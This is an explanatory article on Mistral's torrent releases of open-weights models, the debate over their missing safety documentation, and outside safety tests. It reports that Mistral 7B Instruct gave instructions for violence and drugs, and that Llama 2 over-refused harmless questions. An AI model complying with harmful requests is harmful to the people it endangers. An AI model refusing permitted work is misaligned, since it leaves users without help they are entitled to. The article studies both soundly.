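# Mistral's magnet-link releases and the debate over minimum documentation for open-weights models

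## What Mistral released, and what came with it

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. The company announced its first two public models, Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B in December, by posting a download link for each on Twitter with no explanation. Testers quickly got harmful answers out of Mistral 7B, and an argument followed about what a developer owes the public when it gives a model away.

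Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with those numbers and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A model is open-weights if anyone can download and run its weights, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Some companies instead keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. *Link drop is all you need*, a pnote.eu newsletter piece about Mistral, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example.

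A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since either could plausibly come next. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests often train it to do so at this stage. Moderation here means any mechanism, inside the model or around it, that makes the model refuse or that filters harmful requests and answers. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to explain what it is, what it is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the card is the main text of the model's page.

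### How a magnet link works

Mistral posted magnet links. A magnet link is a line of text that identifies a file by its hash, so that a torrent program can fetch the file from anyone who has a copy. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

Cohen (2008), in *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*, describes the groundwork. The publisher's software cuts the download into pieces of equal size, often 256 kilobytes, and computes a hash for each piece. It lists those hashes in a small record together with the file names and lengths, then hashes the record itself. The result, the info-hash, identifies the whole download. Hazel and Norberg (2008), in *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files*, specify the link built on top of this. Its only compulsory field is the info-hash, normally 40 characters long. When someone pastes the link into a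 torrent program, the program does the following:

1. It looks for peers, meaning other computers that hold some or all of the download. It asks a tracker, a server that keeps a list of them, or it consults a directory spread across the users' own machines.
2. It fetches the record from a peer, hashes it and checks the result against the info-hash in the link.
3. It requests pieces from several peers and checks each piece against the hash in the record.
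4. It offers the pieces that pass to everyone else who wants them. A computer that has the complete download and stays online to share it is called a seeder.

Nobody can amend a file under this system. If Mistral had corrected a single byte of its weights, the hash of that piece, the info-hash and the link would all have changed. The corrected version would have been a new torrent, and the old one would have kept working as long as one seeder stayed online. Mistral could not recall the file either, because it did not control the computers sharing it. It also could not attach a warning later. Besides the hash, a magnet link can hold a display name and some network addresses, and it leads to the file without passing through a Mistral web page.

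This applies only to documentation added after the release. A torrent can hold a whole folder, so Mistral could have included a model card with the weights on the first day.

*$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, from the technology news site 404 Media, emphasized that the release was permanent. That is correct, but it is also true of almost any popular open-weights model, because people copy weights from ordinary hosting sites too. In *Torrent File for AI Model Download*, a Hugging Face user announces a home-made torrent of a later Mistral model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and cites slow downloads from the site as the reason. TheBloke, in *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 GPTQ*, offers a compressed copy of an earlier one. Both copies would have survived if Mistral had deleted its own pages. A hosting site does, however, give the developer a page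 to edit, so that people who arrive later see any corrections. Copies can also include the documentation, and TheBloke's page reproduces Mistral's original card.

### Mistral 7B, September and October 2023

Sources disagree by a day about the first link. 404 Media dates it to Tuesday (26 September), while the Hugging Face page *mistral-7B-v0.1*, which a user wrote from the torrent's contents, gives 27 September. Time zones probably explain the difference. The Twitter post's ID, which encodes the time of posting, gives about 03:44 UTC on the 27th, when it was early morning in Paris and still Tuesday evening in the United States.

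Two posts on the company's website are dated 27 September. The more technical one, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), gives the model's size (7.3 billion parameters), compares its test scores with those of Meta's Llama models, explains how its attention mechanism saves memory, and names the licence, Apache 2.0, under which anyone may use the model "without restrictions". It also introduces a separate chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) explains why the company releases models openly and announces a GitHub repository and a Discord channel, partly to "promote responsible usage". Neither post reports a safety test or describes the base model's training text.

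The technical post now has a short paragraph that calls Instruct "a quick demonstration" and says it "does not have any moderation mechanism." 404 Media checked an archived copy of the page and found that Mistral had added this paragraph after the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger posted examples of the model's harmful answers. 404 Media also reports that a similar line on Hugging Face appeared only after the initial release. The delay was a matter of days at most, since Clark (2023) quotes from the new paragraph in *Import AI 342*, a newsletter dated 2 October. The post still has its original date and does not mark the addition, so anyone who reads it today would assume that the notice had been there from the start.

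The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) followed on 10 October, about two weeks after the link. It gives the full architecture and more test results. A section on guardrails includes a standing instruction to avoid harmful content and a test of that instruction on 175 unsafe prompts. The paper reports nothing about the data behind the base model, and says of the data behind Instruct only that it came from instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face.

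### Which model was in the torrent

Mistral 7B came as two models, a base model and a chat model called Instruct, and the torrent appears to have held only the base. The best evidence is the size of the download, which was 14.5 GB according to pnote.eu. The base model has about 7.24 billion parameters, which take up 14.5 GB at two bytes each, a common storage format. A second model of the same size would have doubled the figure. The torrent's label, mistral-7B-v0.1, also suggests it held the base model, since the chat model's card, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v01*, describes Instruct as a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.1.

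The harmful answers came from Instruct, the chat model Röttger tested, but 404 Media attributes them to "Mistral-7B-v0.1", the name of the base model. The behaviour 404 Media describes sounds like a chat model's. The model answered one question about violence with seven steps, but refused another and suggested a therapist. The headline's "undeletable chatbot" therefore conflates the base model, which was in a file nobody could withdraw, with the chat model, whose Hugging Face page Mistral could edit at any time.

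The difference between the base model and Instruct affects what one could reasonably have expected of each. The base model's card, Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-v01*, calls it "a pretrained base model and therefore" without moderation mechanisms. That reasoning is fair, because nobody has yet trained such a model to refuse anything, but it does not apply to Instruct, which Mistral chose to train for conversation. The torrent of the base model was still not harmless, because Mistral says it used public datasets and "no tricks" to turn that model into a chat model, and other people could do the same.

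### What users had to guess

The user-written page *mistral-7B-v0.1* shows what someone could learn about the model from the torrent alone. It begins, "Released Sept. 27 by MistralAI with no further information." Its writer could copy the model's dimensions from the configuration file, which lists 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes and generates), and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. These figures match those in the paper published two weeks later.

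The rest is conjecture. The page describes the training data as "Potentially, up to 8T tokens, with English, French, Code..." and cites a tweet. For running the model, it suggests "Probably something like the Llama2 models", pastes in an example script from Meta with the Llama file paths still in it, and invites readers to work it out together. The page lists no licence, test results or intended use. It also omits the context length, the amount of text the model can handle at once, which Jiang and colleagues later put at 8,192 tokens.

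Mistral's posts clarified the licence and the scores within a day or so. Neither the posts nor the paper resolved the questions about the training data, and neither confirmed or corrected the guess that it contained eight trillion tokens.

### Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 and January 2024

The gap was longer with Mixtral. On 8 December, Mistral tweeted a link to an 87 GB torrent "with no additional context", the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Mixtral of experts*. VentureBeat (2023) covered it the same day as a release with "nothing but a torrent link", and quoted the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev, who considered Mistral well known for releasing models "without any paper, blog, code or press release". Another interviewee thought the aim was to create buzz. The Decoder's *Mixtral* reported that there were no benchmarks or blog posts about the model yet.

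Users had more to work out this time because Mixtral had an unusual design. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains eight blocks of parameters and a small component called a router picks two of them to process each token. To run the model, people needed to know exactly how the router combined the two results, which they could not learn from the weights alone. A group called DiscoResearch had posted code by 9 December, according to the change history of its *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023). The model card, DiscoResearch's *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*, calls the code "preliminary" and reports the group's own test scores, including 71.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A user then complained that an update had made the model's output worse. The developers replied that they had followed equations from other mixture-of-experts papers, and that these did not match Mistral's implementation.

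Mistral published its write-up on 11 December, three days after the link. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) explains the router and gives the model's true size, 46.7 billion parameters, of which it uses 12.9 billion for any one token. (The name suggests 56 billion, but the experts share part of the network.) It reports two tests for bias and announces a base model and an Instruct model together. It also warns that unless a prompt tells it otherwise, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given", a caution missing from the first version of the September post. This time Mistral included the notice about moderation in its first documentation, without prompting from an outside researcher, but the 87 GB download had already been circulating without it. That download was probably the base model alone, since 46.7 billion parameters at two bytes each fill about 87 GB when a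 gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes.

The paper came out in January 2024. Willison noted it on the 9th in *46 posts tagged “mistral”* and called its lack of any information about the training data "unsurprising but disappointing". The December write-up contained one phrase on the subject, "data extracted from the open Web".

Eliabayev's description, which people still apply to both releases, was accurate about Mixtral for only three days and hardly accurate about Mistral 7B at all, since the company's posts are dated the same day as the link, or the day after in American time zones. Each model got a technical write-up, a paper and pages on Hugging Face. The better complaint is that the documentation was late and thin. It came out after the weights, the September version at first omitted the one sentence about moderation that users most needed, and the papers never described the base models' training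 data.

### The later torrents

Mistral continued to release some of its models this way. On 10 April 2024 it posted only a magnet link to Mixtral 8x22B, a 281 GB download. In *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, Willison (2024) called this the company's "now standard operating procedure". His only source for the context length was rumours on Twitter. The Decoder also relied on early users for the context length and for the model's memory requirement of 258 GB, and expected an official announcement to follow.

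Other releases that year were more conventional. By Willison's account, Mistral NeMo and Mistral Large 2, both from July 2024, came with a description, a licence and the company's own test results. On 11 September 2024, Mistral released Pixtral 12B, its first model to take images as well as text, again by tweeting an unlabelled torrent link. It also announced the model that day at an event in San Francisco. Willison thought the tweet contained so little information that he instead directed readers to an unofficial 25 GB copy on Hugging Face. For further details, he pointed them to the release notes of mistral-common, the company's software library for preparing a model's input.

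## The critics' case: harmful answers and silence about safety

Paul Röttger, who posted shortly before Mistral's notice about moderation, compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media reported, based on that list and its own tests, that the chat model would give instructions for violence, suicide and obtaining illegal drugs, and would argue for ethnic cleansing and racial discrimination.

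Critics complained that the model complied with harmful requests, and that Mistral had neither published any safety tests nor told users that it had run none. Röttger told 404 Media that his "biggest issue" was that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms." He said Mistral had either run no tests or decided not to release them. He accepted that the company might have meant to share an unmoderated model, but thought it should then have said so from the start. He also thought Mistral had a particular duty to address safety because it was well funded, its model would probably be widely used, and it was presenting that model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, for which safety had been a main design principle.

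Röttger wanted disclosure, regardless of how dangerous the answers were. A developer could release a model that refuses nothing and still satisfy him by saying so. Clark objected instead to the absence of any safety work, under the label "Zero safety attempts". He also saw an upside, because users were finding Mistral's models far more helpful than Llama 2. He thought results like that made safety measures look "more like a tax than a benefit."

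### How often the model complied

A list of bad answers proves that a model can produce them, but not how often it does. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured a rate, though it mainly studied exaggerated safety, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The team wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, as in killing a Python process (a running computer program). Others ask about video games, historical events or the definition of a crime. The team then changed as few words as possible to turn these into 200 unsafe questions, for instance by replacing the process with a person.

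They put all 450 questions to three chat models: Mistral 7B Instruct, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and GPT-4. They ran Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, and Mistral 7B Instruct with and without Mistral's guardrail prompt, which instructs the model to avoid harmful content. Three of the authors labelled the answers by hand, two to each answer, and the pairs agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every set-up. Answers that mixed refusal with compliance counted as partial refusals.

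| Percentages from Röttger and colleagues | Safe: refused fully | Safe: refused partly | Unsafe: refused fully | Unsafe: refused partly | Unsafe: complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, guardrail prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
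| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2 | 97.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Instruct complied fully with 128 of the 200 unsafe questions and fully refused only two of the 250 safe ones. Llama 2 was too cautious. With its original prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a violent phrase in an obviously safe setting, such as a video game.

These results support Clark's trade-off for the two open-weights models, but GPT-4 did well on both halves of the test, so the trade-off was not inevitable even in 2023. Later evidence supports this. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weights models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to harmful ones. On one of their benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a model about the size of Mistral's, had rates below 1% for both errors.

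Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so the 64% includes answers that would have been useless to a criminal. They also say that the unsafe questions mainly serve as a check on the safe ones and are not a comprehensive safety test.

A second test was stricter about what it counted as unsafe. For *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, 20 in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. They gave these to 15 models, 11 of them open-weights. Three trained annotators labeled every answer, and the majority label was used. The team did not treat an answer as unsafe if it complied but was too poor to help anyone.

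Mistral's chat model gave unsafe answers to 49% of the prompts, with rates ranging from 35% on child abuse to 65% on scams and fraud. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave none, while the worst model, Dolly v2, did so for 69%. This confirmation of XSTest is only partly independent, because Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen worked on both papers, though the prompts and labelling rules differed.

The Llama 2 result is the best evidence for Röttger's complaint about disclosure. Mistral AI's October paper compared Instruct with the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Instruct scored 6.84 and Llama 2 scored 6.65. Someone choosing between them on the published numbers would have thought them close substitutes, even though Instruct gave unsafe answers to about half of a set of plainly harmful prompts and Llama 2 gave none.

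### What the guardrail prompt changed

Besides posting examples on Twitter, Röttger and colleagues say in a footnote that they shared the model's unsafe answers with Mistral, which shortly afterwards added its release note and created the guardrail prompt. They describe the note as stating that the model was "intentionally unmoderated". In the note, Mistral wrote that the model has no moderation mechanism, which could mean that it had planned this or that it had not yet added one.

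The guardrail prompt is four sentences long and begins, "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." It requires no retraining, and whoever runs the model can include it or leave it out. That fits Arthur Mensch's statement on 4 October that the developers who use a model are responsible for making their applications safe, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

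Mistral AI reported that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts. In outside tests on XSTest, full compliance with unsafe questions fell from 64% to 3.5%, or seven answers. Those seven gave instructions for theft and fraud or argued for discrimination against trans and disabled people. The model now refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but still complied with nearly equivalent requests about other groups.

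On SimpleSafetyTests, the guardrail prompt cut Mistral's unsafe answers from nearly half to 10%. Vidgen and colleagues give the starting rate as 46% when they discuss the prompt and 49% elsewhere. The higher figure is probably right, since the results for the five harm areas average exactly 49%.

Mistral's 100% refusal rate could be accurate for the prompts it used. Its paper gives the number of prompts but does not list them, describe their subjects or explain how the company classified answers as refusals, so readers cannot check whether they were easier than the prompts in outside tests. More importantly, the paper omits the refusal rate without the guardrail prompt. Röttger had complained about the model's behavior without that prompt, which is how it runs for anyone who downloads it and starts asking questions.

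In Mistral's tests, the prompt also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.58. Llama 2's system prompt lowered the same model's score more, to 6.38. To illustrate the difference, Mistral asked both companies' models, each with its own prompt, how to kill a Linux process. Mistral's model answered correctly and Llama 2 refused.

The loss of about a quarter of a point on MT-Bench reveals little about exaggerated safety, because the benchmark mostly covers ordinary tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding, where the problem rarely comes up. On XSTest, which tests for it directly, Instruct fully or partly refused 18.8% of safe questions with the guardrail prompt, up from 1.6% without it. An application maker building on another company's model might accept that increase for a homework helper but reject it for a tool that discusses crime fiction.

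A prompt that works on one model may not work on another. Vidgen and colleagues gave Mistral's guardrail prompt to all 15 models, and the average share of unsafe answers fell from 25% to 16%. It fell from 50% to 15% for Wizard-Mega but rose from 69% to 73% for Dolly v2.

Mistral offered a second safeguard, a prompt that makes the model classify a question or an answer as acceptable or harmful. On Mistral's own test set, 99.4% of the texts the model passed as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all the acceptable ones. Vidgen and colleagues tried the prompt on their 3,000 labelled answers, and it classified only 45% correctly, the worst result of five filters. It caught three quarters of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged most of the safe ones. Part of the gap between the two tests may come from the material, since every safe answer in the 3,000 was a reply to an alarming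 request, and a filter that sees both could easily respond to the request instead of the answer.

Röttger and colleagues concluded that system prompts were a crude way to steer these models and that developers would need other methods, such as further training. The SimpleSafetyTests results hint that training could help. With no system prompt, two versions of Zephyr, a chat model that other developers derived from Mistral 7B, gave unsafe answers to 9% and 36% of the prompts, compared with 49% for Mistral's own chat model. The base model therefore did not make Mistral's result inevitable. These results also suggest that other people could do some of the safety work after a release, which is a point in the company's favour.

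Prompts can protect the users of a finished application, but anyone who runs the weights at home can leave the prompt out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests open-weights models locally, without separate safety filters, to simulate what a motivated user could do. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

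### Objections to the critics' case

Wizard-Mega, OASST and Dolly v2 all gave more unsafe answers than Mistral 7B on SimpleSafetyTests, and many of the open-weights models that Vidgen and colleagues tested had no safeguards at all. It is fair to ask why Mistral attracted so much of the criticism, though Röttger had given his reasons for expecting more of Mistral. The comparison helps Mistral less on disclosure, because Vidgen and colleagues note that several of the other models' creators explicitly acknowledged the risk of harmful answers.

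Another objection is that the information was already online. 404 Media concedes this but replies that search engines do not treat such questions neutrally. When its reporter searched for a way to kill a spouse, the first result was a domestic violence hotline, whereas Mistral's model answered the question. The reply holds up well for people in a crisis or acting on impulse, whom a hotline might divert, but less well for a determined person, who will scroll past it. To find out whether the model made such a person more capable, researchers would have to compare people using it with people using a search engine. Neither XSTest nor SimpleSafetyTests did this.

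Both tests counted answers to questions the researchers had written, and neither measured harm. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may seldom ask such blunt questions, but argue that a model that fails on simple prompts would probably fail on subtler ones too. The critics established that Instruct would usually help with a harmful request, but not that anyone was hurt as a result or that the release made crime or suicide more common.

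These objections weaken the complaint about harmful answers much more than the one about disclosure. If the answers were low-risk, Mistral could have said so and published its reasons. The disclosure complaint has its own weakness, since the notice was missing for only days and anyone who tried a few harmful questions would have discovered the problem. But the notice gave no rate of harmful answers and did not show application makers which subjects were worst.

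Mistral's silence about its training data also hindered the research. Röttger and colleagues suspected that exaggerated safety arises when words such as "killing" appear mostly in dangerous contexts during training, so the model learns to react to the word itself. They could not easily check this for Mistral's model or Llama 2, because neither Mistral nor Meta had published such details.

### Later Mistral models

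In tests of later models, Mistral's still tend to be among the more permissive, but the results vary. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades 15 systems on how often they break its content rules, compared with a reference built from two of the best-performing small open-weights models. Late-2024 versions of Mistral Large and Ministral 8B both received "Fair", which means more than one and a half times as many violations as the reference. Only one system, OLMo, did worse. With a filter on their output, both Mistral models rose to "Good".

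MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402*, however, grades an older Mistral model "Very Good". That fits the same pattern if the system included a filter; otherwise, the older model was safer than its successor.

In May 2025, Euronews' *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) reported a much harsher finding from Enkrypt AI, an American security company that had compared two Mistral models with OpenAI's. The ratio in the headline is alarming but hard to interpret alone, because almost any competitor would look many times worse if OpenAI's rate were very low. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in AI security.

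In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five open-weights models for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing. Mistral Nemo, from July 2024, gave substantive help 57.4% of the time, the highest rate of the five, compared with 16.0% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Nemo was the smallest of the models and Llama 3.3 the largest, so size may explain part of the difference. Google's Gemma 3, one of the five models tested, graded the answers, which is not ideal, but a second model gave the same grades on about 95% of a sample.

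Nemo's results vary widely by subject, from 27% for human trafficking to 100% for designing surveillance systems. An application maker who saw only the average would be badly misinformed about either one.

By spring 2026 Mistral's newest models refused most plainly worded harmful requests, about as often as comparable models did, but their refusals were still easier to get around. In August Mistral released a separate safety classifier that scores text and images against rules the application's developer writes. It does much the same job as the 2023 moderation prompt, but it is a model trained for the purpose.

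Mistral has also become more open about wanting fewer refusals in some areas. When it previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it advertised a score of 82% on a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that people defending software often need to prove a flaw is real, and that refusals get in their way. It also said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities were helping to probe the model for dangerous behaviour before it released the weights. It had announced nothing comparable before posting the link to Mistral 7B.

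## The defenders' case: open models and the application maker's responsibility

A week after the first magnet link, Arthur Mensch answered the critics at a conference. He said the lack of moderation in Mistral 7B "was not a mistake". According to Sifted, he argued that the best way to achieve safety is to build a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it on what it may and may not answer. He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software. In his view, responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker."

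### The model as a tool

Mensch's analogy has considerable merit, because an application maker knows who will use the product and for what, and Mistral did not. A homework helper for children should refuse questions about drugs that a health charity's chatbot should answer. A company that screens posts for racism may need a model that can write racist examples to test its filter. Any single set of refusals will be wrong for somebody. When Mensch spoke, for example, Llama 2 was refusing harmless questions about video games.

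The programming-language analogy suits the base model better than Instruct. A base model is of little use until someone builds on it, but anyone who loaded Instruct could chat with it. People who run Instruct at home are their own application makers, so Mensch's division of labour makes the person who wants a harmful answer responsible for preventing it. Malware authors using a programming language must also work out for themselves how the malware should function, whereas Instruct supplied the steps.

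Mensch conceded that companies like his should give developers the tools to put guardrails on models. Mistral had partly met that standard by 10 October, when its paper offered two prompts. The guardrail prompt worked fairly well, but the classification prompt did badly in outside tests. Shieldstral, the safety classifier Mistral released in August 2026, is closer to what he described. It has 3 billion parameters and open weights, so application makers can run it alongside whatever model they use.

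None of this excuses the missing documentation. If application makers carry the responsibility, they need to know what the developer tested, which subjects gave the worst results and whether the model has any refusal training. Programming languages come with this kind of information. The C standard, for example, has an annex that lists undefined behavior, so programmers can see which operations have no guaranteed result.

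Mensch's answer also makes the omission harder to explain because, as Röttger pointed out, a company that left out moderation on purpose could have said so in its first posts.

### Mistral's reasons for openness

Mistral AI had made a broader case on the day of the release, arguing in part that access to the weights lets application makers choose "the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire" instead of accepting a closed provider's choices. They can also match the model's size to the task, which saves money, and run it on their own machines, which keeps their data private.

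This supports Mensch on moderation, but it doesn't require the default chat model to be unmoderated. A developer can publish a base model for people who want to start from scratch and a chat model that refuses plainly harmful requests, and Mistral was already publishing one of each kind. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that safeguards inside downloadable weights are cheap and easy to remove. That weakens the case for requiring built-in moderation, which would barely slow a determined person. But the requirement would still affect people who never change the defaults, probably including most of those who might ask a chatbot for help in a crisis.

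Mistral AI also argued that open models let public institutions and private companies audit AI systems for flaws. Röttger soon did so, and his findings led to the release note and the guardrail prompt. His team didn't strictly need open weights for this, because it could test GPT-4, a closed model, in the same way. But open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, and because a downloaded model doesn't change, others can repeat a test on it years later.

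Audits like these can replace some disclosure. Anyone who wants to know how often Mistral 7B Instruct refuses harmful requests will learn more from XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests than from Mistral's own paper. But outsiders can only start auditing once the weights are out and can no longer be recalled, and they may never audit a less prominent model. They also cannot reconstruct the training data from the weights.

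The company's remaining argument was political. It presented open models as an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly" and called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". The argument has some merit on moderation, because if three or four companies decide which questions every chatbot will refuse, they have a great deal of influence over what people can read and write. But it does not answer the complaint about silence, because Röttger had not asked Mistral to withhold the weights, and publishing test results would not censor anyone.

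The argument could be right, but Mistral also profits from it. Mensch was still making it in July 2026, when he warned businesses that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* noted that his advice also promoted Mistral's products.

### Safety and context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not sell a model, reached a similar view of moderation. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

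Their main example is phishing. Suppose an attacker asks a model for an email that tells an office worker a project deadline is close and she must click a link. Honest colleagues often send each other emails like that. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model, so the model can't distinguish the phishing email from an ordinary one. To be sure of never helping a phisher, it would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. The defences that work come later, such as mail scanners and blacklists of dangerous addresses, which can catch the attack whether a person or a model wrote the text.

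Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy on social media 50 times as much as false content did.

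This is a strong argument against expecting refusals to stop a careful adversary, but it applies less well to the answers critics collected from Mistral's model. Many of the test questions stated the harmful aim outright, as when 404 Media's reporter asked about killing a spouse, so the model had all the context it needed. Someone who asks about suicide isn't hiding anything either, and no safeguard like a mail scanner stands between that person and the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any context.

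They also propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. At the time, they judged that open models added little risk for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk for non-consensual intimate images. Mistral 7B does well by this standard, at least on the kind of harm the critics tested, because people could already download models that gave more unsafe answers.

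Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Röttger than to Mensch on disclosure. They want outsiders to lead red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results from a system, because developers have a reason to avoid it. A company that learns its model can help hackers, and has no way to prevent that, must either hold the model back or admit that it is releasing a hacking tool, so it is better off not knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers should, morally, bear some of the social costs of misuse, since they profit from beneficial use. Mensch left developers with little responsibility beyond a duty to supply tools.

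### Concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had made a more sweeping case for openness in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to proposals that governments set safety standards for developing the most powerful models and license the companies that build them.

Howard starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool, whether a computer, a pen or an AI model, will never cause harm. He argues that a government demanding such a guarantee would have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The companies running those services would keep full access. If AI became extremely powerful, that access would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate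 them. Others would then steal the weights or spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought it took to train a rival, and the public would end up weaker and no safer. He would prefer to regulate use, so that the law punishes a person who does harm with a general-purpose tool rather than its maker.

Howard distinguishes between developing a model and using it, and argues that development can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This leaves out release, the step in dispute here, which determines who can use the model and whether anyone can stop them. His argument also depends on AI becoming very powerful, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave its owners no power over anyone. In 2023 his case was mainly a warning about where strict rules might lead.

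Howard does not object to requests for a model card, which are very different from licensing requirements. He calls disclosure rules a "useful approach" because people who use models need the information to use them appropriately.

### Could defenders justify the missing documentation?

The arguments so far give defenders a good answer on moderation but almost none on documentation. Defenders could still argue that testing a model and writing up the results takes time, and that a small team that has to produce a full safety report first may never release anything. They could add that early release brings early feedback, such as the free testing that DiscoResearch and its users gave Mixtral.

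Defenders could add that compulsory cards tend to become a formality. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a card for a Mistral model from December 2025, lists "Undisclosed" four times under its training dataset heading, for the type of data, its collection, its labelling and its properties. It also includes an instruction for anyone who builds the model into a system to do additional testing of their own. The card therefore keeps Mensch's division of responsibility but omits much of the information that would help an application maker act on it.

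The point about cost is reasonable for a student or a university group but weaker for Mistral, which had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch. Its October paper included a small safety test, so it could clearly afford one. Either Mistral or a student could have disclosed at no cost that they had run no safety tests.

A developer can also get early feedback while disclosing what it hasn't checked, and people give better feedback when they know this. A company with its own servers can collect some before it gives up control of the weights. Mistral did this with Large 4, offering a preview through its own service on October 6, 2026. It kept training the model and released the weights on October 29. Mistral says it used the feedback from the preview.

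The worry that documentation will become a formality is harder to answer, as NVIDIA's card shows. But it is an objection to long forms with boxes that a developer can leave blank, not to one plain statement of what the developer tested and found.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 the debate over open weights became a national policy issue in the United States. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that approached the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

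On 24 July, 25 companies and groups responded with an open letter, published on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Mistral signed, as did Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the three biggest names missing were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell closed models and had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Some signatories had commercial motives, and Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

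The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a large community of outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. Mistral had made the point about outside researchers in 2023. Howard had similarly argued for giving defenders access, saying that well-meaning people far outnumber those who are not and would use powerful models to protect themselves.

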